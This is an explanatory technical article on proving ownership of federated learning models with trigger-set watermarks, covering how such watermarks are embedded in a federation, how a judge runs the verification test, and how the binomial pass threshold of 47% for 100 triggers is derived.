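# Verifying ownership of federated learning models with trigger-set watermarks: the threshold test and what it proves

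## Federated learning, model theft and the trigger-set test

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stay with the many parties who hold them. These parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains the shared model on its own data and sends back only an update, and a central server combines the updates into the next version of the shared model, called the global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the photos and messages on them would make good training data but are often too private to collect in one place. Google has used federated learning to improve the suggestions on its phone keyboard, and Apple has used it to improve voice recognition.

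Federated learning protects the data much better than it protects the model. Every client receives a working copy of the model, and a dishonest client can sell it. One remedy is to train the model to give secret wrong answers to a few unusual inputs, so that the owner can later recognise a copy by checking its answers to those inputs.

### One round of federated averaging

Most federated systems in this literature use federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues. Training proceeds in rounds of four steps.

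1. The server picks a random group of clients and sends each of them the current global model, meaning all its parameters (the numbers, often millions of them, that fix how the model behaves).
2. Each client overwrites its local model with these parameters and trains it on its own data, usually for several passes.
3. Each client sends its changed parameters back to the server.
4. The server averages them, weighting each client by the number of examples it holds.

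If client *k* holds $n_k$ examples and returns parameters $w^k$, and the group holds $n$ examples in all, the new global model is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k .$$

If two clients hold 600 and 200 images, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the larger client returns 0.10 for a parameter and the smaller returns 0.30, the weighted average is 0.15.

It is not obvious that averaging two neural networks should give anything useful, and often it doesn't. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers from different random starting values, and the average of the two was bad. When both began from the same values, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either parent. So the server has to hand out a common starting point in every round, and since a client needs all the parameters to train the model, it has to hand out the whole thing. (There is a variant,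 split learning, in which the server keeps the middle layers to itself. It is a different protocol, and the marking schemes below don't use it.)

How well averaging works depends on how the data are distributed among the clients. Data are IID, short for "independent and identically distributed", when each client's examples are a random sample of the whole, and non-IID when they are not. Real clients' data are non-IID, because people photograph and type different things. To test a difficult case, McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by digit and divided it so that most of their 100 clients saw only two digits. With one choice of settings, a small network needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on the IID split and 229 on the sorted one. The main experiments on watermarking federated models use the easier IID split.

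Many systems add secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates and nothing else about them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) does this with random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose Ann's update is 5, Ben's is 3, and the two have privately agreed on the random number 40. Ann adds it and sends 45, Ben subtracts it and sends −37, and the server adds the two messages to get 8. Neither message reveals the update behind it. (The real protocol does this modulo a fixed number for every pair of clients, and it also handles phones that drop out halfway.) According to *CQSA* (2026), a newer protocol of the same kind, a server that cannot see individual updates is also worse at detecting clients that misbehave. Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server, but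 it does not hide the global model from the clients.

### How a client steals the model

On a phone, the training software may be designed to hide the model from the user. In *WAFFLE*, the first scheme for marking federated models, Tekgul, Xia and colleagues (2020) assume that a determined client can get around this by reverse-engineering the software or inspecting it while it runs. Encrypting the parameters during local training would help, but it would also slow training and use more bandwidth for honest clients. A thief doesn't need to stay until the last round, because the global model from the round before is about as accurate as the final one.

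With language models, clients often train and exchange only an adapter, a small add-on to a large model that otherwise stays fixed. But each client still runs the large model and the adapter together, and *EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption as the image papers, that any client can steal a valuable snapshot.

Shao, Yang and colleagues (2022) call this theft model leakage in *FedTracker*. In rough outline, their malicious client trains honestly because it wants a good model, saves a copy in some round, and sells it or offers it online as a paid service. Before selling or deploying the copy, it may try to remove any hidden mark, for instance by training the copy further on its own data (fine-tuning) or by deleting parameters that matter little (pruning). Tekgul and colleagues add that a client with little data gains a lot by stealing, whereas one with plenty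 would rather train its own model.

Who owns a federated model depends on the federation. For Tekgul and colleagues, the owner is the company that commissioned the training, and the clients only contribute data. For Shao and colleagues, the model belongs to the whole group. In both cases, an owner who finds a suspicious service can usually access it only through an API, a public interface that takes inputs and returns answers.

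All clients normally hold the same global model, so its watermark can link a leaked copy to the federation but not to the client that leaked it. Identifying that client requires a different mark in each client's copy, which is a harder problem and a separate line of research.

### Reading the weights or querying the API

A white-box test looks for a hidden mark, or watermark, in a model's parameters, while a black-box test looks for it using only the model's answers.

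*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the classic white-box design. The owner multiplies a set of the model's weights by a fixed matrix to get a short list of numbers, then reads each number above zero as a 1 and each number below zero as a 0. During training, an extra term in the loss (the quantity that training reduces) pushes the weights until these bits match a string the owner has chosen. To check a suspect model, the owner repeats the multiplication with that model's weights and counts how many bits differ from the string. The string can encode a name or a serial number. In *BlackCATT*, Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that such marks hold more information and are more reliable than black-box ones.

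A white-box check requires someone to hand over the weights. A thief who runs a paid service will not volunteer them, and Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues think public scrutiny of the weights is unlikely in practice. Some schemes therefore use both kinds of mark, so that a black-box match might be enough evidence to force an inspection of the weights.

A black-box test needs no cooperation from the accused beyond an open API. It pays for this in other ways. The mark is usually "zero-bit", so it can be present or absent but spells nothing out. According to *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025), black-box marks also tend to be less robust, and a thief can attack them by tampering with the outputs or by reconstructing the secret inputs. (That paper proposes a white-box method, so it has some stake in the comparison.)

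### The trigger set

Black-box watermarks mostly rely on a trigger set, a group of secret inputs with assigned labels, usually wrong ones, that the owner trains the protected model to return. Tekgul and colleagues generate 100 images of random noise. For a classifier with ten classes, they create ten patterns, each with its own colour, shape, orientation and position, and assign one to each class. Ten of the noise images carry the airplane pattern, for example, and the model must label all ten "airplane". A model trained separately for the same task has not learned to connect that pattern with airplanes, though it may give the label by chance.

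Neural networks can memorise some arbitrary exceptions like these because they have far more parameters than their task requires. Security researchers first knew the effect as an attack called a backdoor, in which someone tampers with training so that the model misbehaves on inputs only the attacker knows. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) used the same effect to help owners identify their models. Its triggers were 100 abstract images with randomly drawn labels, such as "automobile". On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a model trained with these triggers gave the assigned label for all 100, while an ordinary model did so for 7. Their accuracy on normal photographs was about the same, at 93.8% and 93.4% respectively.

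When a model is trained by federated learning rather than in one place by one party, the server typically adds the triggers by training the global model on them a little more after each averaging step.

Adi and colleagues also wrote down what a marking scheme is, and later papers build on their version. It consists of three procedures.

- **KeyGen** makes the keys. It draws a trigger set with its labels, which form the secret marking key, and computes a commitment to each trigger and each label. A commitment is a cryptographic digest that fixes a secret without revealing it. The commitments form the verification key, and the owner publishes them with a timestamp.
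- **Mark** takes a model and the marking key and trains the model until it gives the assigned labels.
- **Verify** takes both keys and a suspect model. It checks that every assigned label really is wrong, that the triggers and labels fit the published commitments, and that the suspect model returns the assigned label for all but a small tolerated share of the triggers. If any check fails, the answer is no.

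The three procedures must satisfy five properties. *Correctness* means that a model marked with an honestly made key passes Verify. *Functionality-preserving* means that the marked model performs its intended task as well as an unmarked one. *Unremovability* means that a thief who knows how the scheme works can't produce an equally accurate model without the mark in much less time than training from scratch would take. *Unforgeability* means that someone who has seen only the published commitments can't pose as the owner. *Non-trivial ownership* means that nobody can prepare a key in advance that will pass Verify on models they have never seen.

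Adi and colleagues prove that their construction has all five properties, but the proof depends on assumptions that may not hold for real networks. For unremovability, it assumes a backdoor that is hard to remove, and whether a real trained network contains one has to be tested by experiment. For non-trivial ownership, it assumes that an unmarked model labels meaningless images uniformly at random, but real networks may well favor certain labels even on noise.

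Most of the evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Zhao and colleagues compared nine federated schemes, seven of which apply only to computer vision, and Tekgul and colleagues tested theirs in a simulated federation of 100 clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Work on other models has begun, for example *FedOT* (2026) for image generators, but *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* (Fan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists watermarking as an open problem for large general-purpose models.

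### One session, from the first query to the verdict

*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) describes a complete verification session run by a judge, a third party whom both sides trust. The paper addresses a different kind of theft, in which the thief copies a model by querying it and training on its outputs, but nearly all of the procedure carries over to federated learning.

Suppose a company has trained a ten-class image classifier by federated learning and watermarked it with 100 patterned noise images. It has published a commitment to the model on a timestamped public board, then a commitment to the trigger set. Later it finds an image-labelling service that it suspects is using its model. The company gives the judge the service's API address and sends the triggers, their labels and the protected model over a confidential channel.

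The judge first checks that the triggers and the model match the published commitments and that the dates are in the right order. If either check fails, the session ends.

The judge then queries the service with 100 trigger images. If the service returns "airplane" for a noise image with the airplane pattern, that is a match, while "truck" for an image with the automobile pattern is not. The judge needs only the top label for each image, and the service's accuracy on real photographs doesn't affect the test. If 96 of the 100 images match, the trigger-set accuracy is 96%, about what Tekgul and colleagues measured on a simulated CIFAR-10 model after a single thief had fine-tuned its copy for 100 passes over its data.

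The judge compares this figure with a threshold fixed beforehand. Tekgul and colleagues use 47% for 100 triggers and ten classes, calculated from the probability of matching triggers by guessing, so 96% counts as a match. Szyller and colleagues use an equivalent test that sets a maximum share of wrong answers. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) applies the same kind of test to a quite different type of classifier and requires at least 14 matches out of 50 triggers at its stricter setting for ten classes.

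One check needs changing for a federated model. Szyller and colleagues have the judge run the triggers through the owner's model and confirm that it does *not* give the assigned labels. This stops a claimant from submitting ordinary photographs with their correct labels, which any accurate classifier would match. But a federated global model carries the watermark itself, so it would give the assigned labels and fail the check. The check in Adi and colleagues' Verify prevents the same false claims by comparing the assigned labels with the true ones, so it also works when the owner's model is watermarked.

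If every check succeeds, the judge rules that the suspect model derives from the protected one. The accused can contest this by producing a model with an earlier commitment, which opens a dispute about ownership rather than copying. The session also reveals all 100 triggers to whoever runs the API, who can then train the model to answer them differently in later tests.

### False positives and false negatives

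The test can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a match reported for an independent model, one trained for the same task without using the protected model. A false negative is a missed match for a derived model, one copied from the protected model, with or without later changes. With the threshold at 47%, an independent model that happened to give 50 of the 100 assigned labels would be a false positive, and a stolen copy pruned so heavily that it gave only 40 would be a false negative. For the same models and triggers, raising the threshold can only reduce false positives and increase false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

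Both definitions depend on a model's history, but the test examines only the model's answers. Adi and colleagues ask how much someone can change a model before it stops being the owner's, and they leave the question open. A model trained on the protected model's answers fits neither definition, since it is neither a copy nor independent. This case worried Szyller and colleagues, but Tekgul and colleagues set it aside for federated learning, arguing that a client with little data could not train such a model without a marked loss of accuracy.

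Papers use different names for the two errors. *When Federated Learning meets Watermarking* (Lansari, Bellafqira and colleagues, 2023) uses "reliability" for a low rate of false negatives and "integrity" for a low rate of false positives. Szyller and colleagues use "reliability" mainly for protection against false positives, and Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues put both errors under "integrity". A "reliable" watermark may therefore be one that thieves rarely escape detection by, or one that rarely leads to accusations against honest developers.

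## Where the trigger set comes from and how it enters a federated model

A stolen copy can pass the test only if the protected model learned the triggers before the theft. This is easy to arrange when one party trains the model alone, but in federated learning the owner who wants the watermark often has no training data.

### Why the usual method fails in a federation

When one party holds the model and all the data, it can put a few triggers into every training batch, so the model learns them together with its real task. Lansari and colleagues explain that a network tends to keep two tasks it learns at once, but tends to lose the first if it learns them one after the other, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A server without task data can only train on the triggers by themselves, so the model may forget its real task.

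The clients have task data, but any of them may be the thief, so Tekgul and colleagues withhold the triggers from all of them. Averaging would also weaken any watermark that a single client embedded. Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, and one shifts a parameter by 0.5 to fit the triggers. If the other nine leave that parameter unchanged, the average moves by only 0.05. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) calls this effect "dilution".

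The server could try to embed the triggers just once. If it does so after the last round, the final model carries the watermark, but a copy stolen one round earlier does not. If it does so before the first round, every copy starts out with the watermark, but the model then goes through a hundred or more rounds of ordinary training without the triggers.

### Re-training on the server after every round

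WAFFLE, the scheme of Tekgul and colleagues, embeds the triggers before the first round and then repairs the watermark after every round.

1. The server trains the new, randomly initialised model on the triggers alone until it gives all the assigned labels. With patterned noise images this takes 25 passes over the trigger set for MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10.
2. The server and the clients run an ordinary round of federated averaging.
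3. The server trains the averaged model on the triggers alone, and stops when trigger-set accuracy reaches 98% or after 100 passes, whichever comes first.
4. The server sends out the repaired model for the next round, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

The server re-trains the model every time before sending it out, so a client who copies it on arrival gets a marked model in any round. To protect the real task, the server re-trains with a small learning rate (the size of each adjustment), which on MNIST is 0.005, compared with 0.1 for the clients.

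The clients do nothing new, and secure aggregation can stay in place, because the server needs only the average. The extra work is small. With patterned noise, the server's re-training passes numbered about 3% of the clients' passes over their own data.

Tekgul and colleagues compared WAFFLE with embedding the watermark only at the start. Their simulation used IID data, with ten clients taking part in each round. They tried four schedules, from 250 rounds with one local pass each to 100 rounds with twenty, and averaged the results over four kinds of trigger.

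| Trigger-set accuracy after the last round | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded once, before the first round | 27% | 15% |
| Embedded before the first round and repaired after every round (WAFFLE) | about 99% | about 99% |

The CIFAR-10 model's 15% accuracy on the triggers was close to the 10% expected from guessing. Both models that received the triggers only once would have fallen short of the 47% threshold even if no thief had altered them. WAFFLE's models passed the test from about the tenth round, before they performed well on their real task. Patterned-noise triggers reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most 0.2 percentage points on MNIST and 0.7 on CIFAR-10.

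The comparison covers only two extremes, so it doesn't show whether repairing the watermark every fifth round, for example, would be enough. The paper's own method was also tested on a harder split, in which each client held images of only two classes. Trigger-set accuracy stayed high, but CIFAR-10 needed more re-training.

The initial embedding is easier to remove if the starting model is public, as it often is when a company adapts a pre-trained network. Sakhnovych (2024) points out in *Black-box Model Watermarking in Federated Learning* that a client with both the public weights and the first marked version can compute how the triggers changed the weights and subtract that change from a stolen copy.

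### Why batch normalisation breaks the method

Tekgul and colleagues made an important choice in using a version of the VGG-16 network without batch normalisation. Batch-normalisation layers, which many modern image networks contain, rescale the signals passing through them to a standard mean and spread, using running averages collected during training. Noise images have quite different averages from photographs, so a few training passes over them can spoil the rescaling for real inputs.

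Shao and colleagues applied WAFFLE to versions of AlexNet and VGG-16 that did have these layers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86% to 90% without a watermark and 21% to 33% with WAFFLE, too low for the models to be useful.

Their own scheme, FedTracker, also re-trains on the server but changes two things. It freezes the batch-normalisation layers while the model trains on the triggers, and it restricts the direction of each training step. The server can't store old task data for this purpose, so it keeps the sum of all the global updates so far, $m$, as a record of the direction in which the real task improves. If a step $g$ that would help with the triggers points against $m$, the server replaces it with the closest step that doesn't:

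$$\min_{\tilde g}\ \lVert g-\tilde g\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \tilde g, m\rangle \ge 0 .$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, with $m = (1, 0)$ and a trigger-set step of $g = (-3, 4)$. The first component of $g$ points against $m$ and would undo progress on the task, so the server removes it and uses $\tilde g = (0, 4)$.

With both changes, accuracy on the real task stayed within one percentage point of an unmarked model on IID data. Removing the restriction lowered accuracy by at most 3.21 points, far less than the drop under WAFFLE, so the frozen layers probably account for most of the improvement over WAFFLE.

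The watermark was not always as strong as WAFFLE's, though. AlexNet reached a trigger-set accuracy of 98.9% with ten clients but only 82.7% with fifty, while VGG-16 stayed above 99% in both cases. An owner can't assume that a protected model starts out with trigger-set accuracy near 100%, because the accuracy depends on the architecture and the number of clients.

### When one client embeds the triggers

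Re-training on the server requires a server that can read the model. Some federations prevent this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add up encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The server averages the clients' updates and never sees the result. (With secure aggregation it would see the average.)

Yang, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning*, describe a typical case. A company wants a model but lacks the data, so it trains one together with its customers and hires an outside firm to run the server. The company joins the training as one of the clients, the "initiator", and embeds the triggers itself. It adds them to its own training data, trains as usual, multiplies its whole update by a factor $\lambda$, encrypts it and sends it off. The factor is

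$$\lambda = \frac{N}{n},$$

where $N$ is the total number of clients and $n$ the number that the server picks in each round. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients, $\lambda$ is 10.

The factor $\lambda$ makes up for the rounds that the initiator misses. With 10 of 100 clients per round, the initiator takes part about once in ten rounds. An update ten times as large then has roughly the same effect as ten ordinary updates, if the initiator's updates would have been similar from round to round, which is plausible when the learning rate is small. The initiator's updates are still diluted, because scaling gives it only about the influence of one client who takes part in every round. If $\lambda$ is too small, the model may not learn the triggers. A very large $\lambda$ can damage the model, because it also magnifies what the initiator learned from its own ordinary data.

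Yang and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 clients. They trained two kinds of network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, dividing the data in one IID and two non-IID ways. Trigger-set accuracy was at least 98.9% in every combination, and accuracy on the real task fell by less than one percentage point in most cases. They measured trigger-set accuracy on 1,000 images built by the same secret recipe as the 100 used in training, so the models had learned the recipe and not just the individual images.

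Unlike the server in WAFFLE, the initiator can't repair the watermark in rounds it misses. Sakhnovych notes that when a scheme builds up a watermark over many rounds, it is unclear how well it protects the models produced in earlier rounds, some of which may already be worth stealing.

There is also a security objection, because an attacker planting a harmful backdoor in a federated model would train on mislabelled inputs and enlarge the update, just as the initiator does. Shao and colleagues object to client-side embedding in general because nobody can easily monitor what the clients put in. Encryption makes monitoring harder still, since the server can't inspect the updates at all. For federations where the server can read the model, *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning* (2024) proposes that the server reconstruct the clients' triggers before deployment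 and confine their effect so that they can't do harm.

### When every client embeds its own

Li, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *FedIPR*, treat every client as a possible owner with its own secret watermark. (How several owners share one model, and what happens to the error rates when they all test it, is a separate problem.) Each client makes its own trigger set and, if it likes, a bit string to hide in the weights for a white-box test. It then trains on its data and its watermarks together by minimising a combined loss. For client $k$, the loss is

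$$L_k = L_{D_k} + \alpha_k\, L_{T_k} + \beta_k\, L_{B_k,\theta_k} .$$

The first term measures the errors on the client's ordinary data $D_k$, and the second measures the errors on its triggers $T_k$. The third penalises the model when the bits that the client reads from the model's weights, using its secret settings $\theta_k$, differ from its chosen string $B_k$. The coefficients $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ set how much each watermark counts, and a client that doesn't want one of the watermarks sets its coefficient to zero. In practice the clients add triggers to their ordinary batches, which amounts to $\alpha_k = 1$. The server averages the results as usual and doesn't need any information about the watermarks.

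Each client embeds its triggers by the usual method of centralised watermarking, applied to its own data. No client enlarges its update, so for the triggers to survive averaging, each client has to train on them again whenever it takes part. With 5, 10 or 20 clients and 50 to 300 triggers each, average trigger-set accuracy was between 97.6% and 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes.

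The triggers only slightly reduced accuracy on the main task. With 20 clients and 100 triggers each, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 91.7% for unmarked training. Embedding 100-bit strings in the weights lowered it to 90.6%.

Results were weaker when only some of the clients trained in each round. In the worst cases Li and colleagues report for ten clients with 80 triggers each, trigger-set accuracy fell to 68.8% on CIFAR-10 and 62.5% on CIFAR-100. Sakhnovych notes that Li and colleagues do not address how the timing of a client's participation affects the embedding, or how high trigger-set accuracy is during training. The experiments also used few clients. A federation of phones may have thousands, most of them idle in any given round, and it would be unwise to extend these results to that case.

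### What the triggers are made of

The choice of triggers depends mostly on who has task data. The table lists the main kinds, and its last column gives the number of passes Tekgul and colleagues used to teach a new model 100 triggers before the first round.

| Kind of trigger | What the maker needs | Who can make it | Passes, MNIST / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with a pattern for each class | Input size and number of classes | Server or client | 25 / 30 |
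| Plain noise with random labels | Input size and number of classes | Server or client | 150 / 200 |
| Unrelated images with random labels | A stock of outside images | Server or client | 80 / 55 |
| Task images with an added mark and a wrong label | Task data | Client | 90 / 60 |
| Noise patches placed by a secret key | Input size, number of classes and a key | Server or client | not tested |
| Adversarial examples | Task data and a trained model | Client | not tested |

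Tekgul and colleagues designed their patterned noise, WAFFLEPATTERN, for an owner who has only the model's specification. Images in each class share a pattern, so the model has just one simple feature to learn per class. Plain noise needs just as little preparation, but its images have nothing in common, so the model has to memorise them one by one. On MNIST, plain noise also lowered final accuracy on the real task to between 97.6% and 98.1%, compared with about 99% for an unmarked model. On CIFAR-10, accuracy barely fell.

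Unrelated images are easy to collect, and Tekgul and colleagues took theirs from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. But these images needed more re-training to restore the watermark. On MNIST, it came to about 10% of the clients' passes, compared with 3% for patterned noise.

A marked task image might be a photograph of a bird with a small logo in one corner and the label "truck". The owner needs photographs from the task to make one, so a company that never sees its users' data can't use this kind of image. Tekgul and colleagues included it only for comparison.

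Yang and colleagues wanted triggers that an outsider would find hard to forge. They divide the image into a grid and draw a secret key, which is a random order of the squares and a random order of the labels. For the first label in the key, they fill the first square with noise and leave the rest of the image black. They fill the first two squares for the second label, the first three for the third, and so on. The model learns to classify triggers by the position of the noise and can ignore its details. With a 4 × 4 grid and ten classes, there are about $10^{17}$ possible keys.

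Li and colleagues use adversarial examples, which are ordinary images with small changes computed to make a model give a wrong answer. The standard method, projected gradient descent, changes the pixels in small steps, recalculating each time which change would push the model most strongly towards the wrong label. It keeps the total change within a fixed limit. Anyone making these examples therefore needs task images and a model whose internal workings they can inspect, and a client has both.

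These images already push a model towards the assigned label before any embedding. That should make them easier to learn, but an independent model may also assign them that label, which would raise the rate of false matches.

In *Who Leaked the Model?* (2023), a neural network turns images from outside the task into triggers. Fifty triggers were enough for a trigger-set accuracy above 98%, while accuracy on the real task fell by about 2%. *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025) mentions a scheme that gives the model an extra, private output class for the triggers, so the owner doesn't have to mislabel them as a real class.

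Noise triggers are convenient to make, but a thief can easily spot them and program the stolen service to refuse inputs that look nothing like photographs. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tried making less obvious triggers from natural images, with smaller changes to the pixels, but accuracy on the real task was slightly lower and watermark detection was weaker.

### Embedding methods from 2025 and 2026

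Most newer schemes are also designed to identify who leaked the model, so the server has to maintain many differently marked versions of it and still combine what the clients learn.

One solution is to make new marked copies of the model in each round. Sakhnovych describes an older scheme, Merkle-Sign, in which the server keeps an unmarked model, embeds the watermark in a copy before each round, and applies the clients' updates to the unmarked original. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that re-embedding the watermark each round often fails for trigger sets, because a quick embedding is either too weak to detect or so strong that the model can no longer do its main task.

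In BlackCATT, the server keeps the marked copies from round to round. It averages only the clients' changes from the round and adds this average to every copy, so the earlier embedding stays in place. Then it trains each copy on the triggers for one pass, with a learning rate a hundred times smaller than the clients'.

The server also adjusts the triggers to suit the models, whereas earlier schemes fix them at the start. It begins with 250 images of random noise and changes their pixels slightly each round to make the assigned labels easier to learn. This is the technique behind adversarial examples, but the server needs no task data because it starts from noise.

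The models learn the triggers sooner, but the trigger set now changes during training. In one experiment, two clients merged their copies from round 250 and leaked the result. The server failed to identify either client in 8% of trials when it used the triggers from that round, and in 72% when it used those from round 1,500, the final round. An owner would therefore benefit from keeping old versions of the triggers and publishing a commitment to each version it might want to use.

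*Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) instead reserves one part of the model's parameters for the real task and another for the watermark. The server gives each client a copy that combines the shared task parameters with that client's own watermark. Keeping the watermarks out of the shared part should protect them from dilution.

Outside image classification, triggers have to take other forms, such as rare words in language models. In the scheme of Zhao and colleagues, only text containing a particular client's triggers passes the test for that client. *FedOT* does not use a trigger set. It trains the part of an image generator that produces the final picture to hide a string of bits in every image, and a separate network reads the string back. The owner needs only some of the pictures that a suspect service produces, and does not have to send secret inputs or compare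 trigger-set accuracy with a threshold.

### Who knows the triggers

Since a thief who learns the triggers can train them away, each design depends on a small circle of people keeping a secret.

In WAFFLE, only the owner and the server know the trigger set. Tekgul and colleagues assume that the server is incorruptible, even where it runs in the owner's own cloud. In FedTracker and BlackCATT, the server is also trusted and holds the full trigger set. In the scheme of Yang and colleagues, only the initiator knows the triggers, and the firm that runs the server learns nothing about them. In FedIPR, each client knows only its own trigger set, so a careless client gives away only its own watermark.

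Testing a model in front of a judge exposes triggers to more people. Yang and colleagues send the judge only some of the triggers, to keep the rest for later cases. This may not help much with their grid design, because ten triggers, one for each class, reveal the order in which the squares fill up, and the stolen model's answers supply the labels. Anyone who logs the queries to the service could work out the whole key and then generate enough triggers to train the watermark away.

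## The threshold and the probability of passing by chance

A ten-class model that has never seen the triggers will still match some of their labels by chance. If it guesses at random on 100 triggers, it should match about ten, with a standard deviation of three. The owner needs a threshold that guessing can't plausibly reach, and usually finds one by calculating the probability of each number of chance matches.

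### The test as a hypothesis test

The null hypothesis in this test is that the suspect model is independent, so any matches are due to chance. The judge counts the matches and calculates the p-value, the probability that an independent model would produce at least that many. If the p-value is below a limit fixed in advance, usually written α, the judge rejects the null hypothesis and reports a watermark match.

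The judge can calculate the threshold before sending any queries. It is the smallest number of matches with a p-value below α, divided by the number of triggers. With 50 triggers, ten classes and α = 0.001, the smallest number of matches is 14, which is where the stricter setting in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* comes from.

The same paper gives a slightly different null hypothesis, that the suspect model arose independently of the owner's secret key, from which the owner generated the triggers and their labels. The two versions differ for a model that someone copied before the owner embedded the watermark, because that model is stolen but independent of the key. The calculation concerns independence from the key, so it also covers independently developed models, whose developers have never seen the key.

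### The binomial formula

Suppose an independent model gives any one trigger its assigned label with probability $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of classes, and that matches on different triggers are statistically independent. The probability that the model passes by chance then follows from the number of triggers and the threshold.

With three triggers and ten classes, a guessing model matches the first two triggers and misses the third with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The missed trigger could be any of the three, so the probability of exactly two matches is 0.027. The probability of three matches is 0.001, so the model gets at least two matches with probability 0.028, or about once in 36 attempts.

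For $n$ triggers, the same reasoning gives the probability of at least $k$ matches:

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n-j}.$$

Here $\binom{n}{j}$ is the number of ways to choose which $j$ of the $n$ triggers match. This sum is the upper tail of a binomial distribution.

Szyller and colleagues count errors instead of matches. They write $L$ for the share of triggers on which the suspect model does *not* give the assigned label, and the model passes if $L$ is below a tolerated error rate $e$. Their formula is

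$$P(L<e) = \sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor en \rfloor} \binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{m-1}{m}\right)^{i}\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n-i},$$

where $\lfloor en \rfloor$ is $en$ rounded down to a whole number. Since $i$ errors are the same thing as $n-i$ matches, this is the first formula with $k = n - \lfloor en \rfloor$.

The tolerated error rate $e$ must be lower than the error rate of pure guessing, which is $(m-1)/m$ for $m$ classes, or 90% for ten classes. (The paper prints this as $(1-m)/m$, which is negative.) It must also be higher than the error rate of a real copy on the triggers, or the test will miss real copies. With many classes, these limits are far apart. For 256 classes and 70 triggers, Szyller and colleagues suggest an $e$ of 0.8, so a model passes with only 15 matches. A guessing model would match one trigger in 256 on average, so it would usually match none of the 70.

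Adi et al. and Szyller et al. also use the formula for a dishonest claimant who prepares a trigger set in advance and hopes that somebody else's model will happen to match it. The probability of passing by chance is the same as for an innocent model tested on a real owner's triggers, as long as nobody could fit the triggers to the model.

### Where the two assumptions come from

The chance level of $1/m$ comes from Adi and colleagues' assumption that an unmarked model assigns random labels to images with no right answer, so that each label has probability $1/|L|$, where $|L|$ is the number of labels. The randomness comes from training. Under this assumption, if 100 teams each trained a ten-class model and showed it the same abstract picture, about ten models should label it "automobile". Adi and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption and do not derive it from anything about neural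 networks.

Szyller and colleagues also use $1/m$ "for simplicity", but their triggers are ordinary inputs that have a right answer, and the assigned label is wrong. If an independent model classifies 95% of such images correctly, it can match the assigned label on at most 5% of them, which is half the 10% used in the formula for ten classes. The true probability of passing by chance is therefore lower than the calculated one, so the error favours the accused.

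For other triggers, the chance level is much higher than $1/m$. In *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking*, Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017) use images very close to the boundary between two classes. Their models sort handwritten digits into ten classes, but the paper assumes that only two answers are possible near a boundary, each with probability 1/2. Le Merrer and colleagues acknowledge that no analysis could be precise and also cover every model's behaviour, and they offer this assumption as a plausible substitute.

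Zhao and colleagues also test language models that write free text and so have no fixed list of classes. They count a match when the output contains a preset target. Setting the chance level for these models requires estimating how often an unmarked model would produce that target.

The owner can avoid much of this guesswork by drawing the labels at random. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, each trigger gets its own label, drawn uniformly and without regard to any model. Suppose an independent model is so biased that it labels all noise images "frog". With ten classes, each trigger still has exactly a 1/10 chance of having been assigned "frog", and the same is true of any other label a model might predict. Matches on different triggers are also independent, because their labels are drawn separately. The argument holds only if the owner draws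 the labels once and publishes a commitment to them before seeing the suspect model. Otherwise, the owner could keep drawing until the labels fit.

The patterned noise of Tekgul and colleagues does not meet this condition, because the ten images that share a pattern also share a label, and a model that has never seen them might well treat all ten alike. In the extreme case, the model gives all ten images with a pattern the same answer, chosen at random. Matches then come in blocks of ten, and the model scores at least 50% if it guesses five or more of the ten patterns correctly. The probability of that is about one in 600, whereas the formula for 100 independent answers gives less than one in $10^{20}$. Real models probably fall in between, and only experiments with independent models can show where.

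*ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that every label is equally likely and calculates the threshold from how often the suspect model gives each label.

### How 100 triggers and ten classes give 47%

Tekgul and colleagues require a confidence above $1-2^{-64}$, so the probability that a model passes by chance must be below $2^{-64}$, which is about $5.4 \times 10^{-20}$, or one in 18 billion billion. Passing by chance is then less likely than guessing a random 64-bit password on the first attempt.

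With 100 triggers and ten classes, the binomial formula gives these values:

| Matches out of 100 | Probability that a guessing model gets at least this many |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.04 |
| 21 | 0.0008 |
| 45 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 46 | 2.8 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 47 | 3.6 × 10⁻²¹ |

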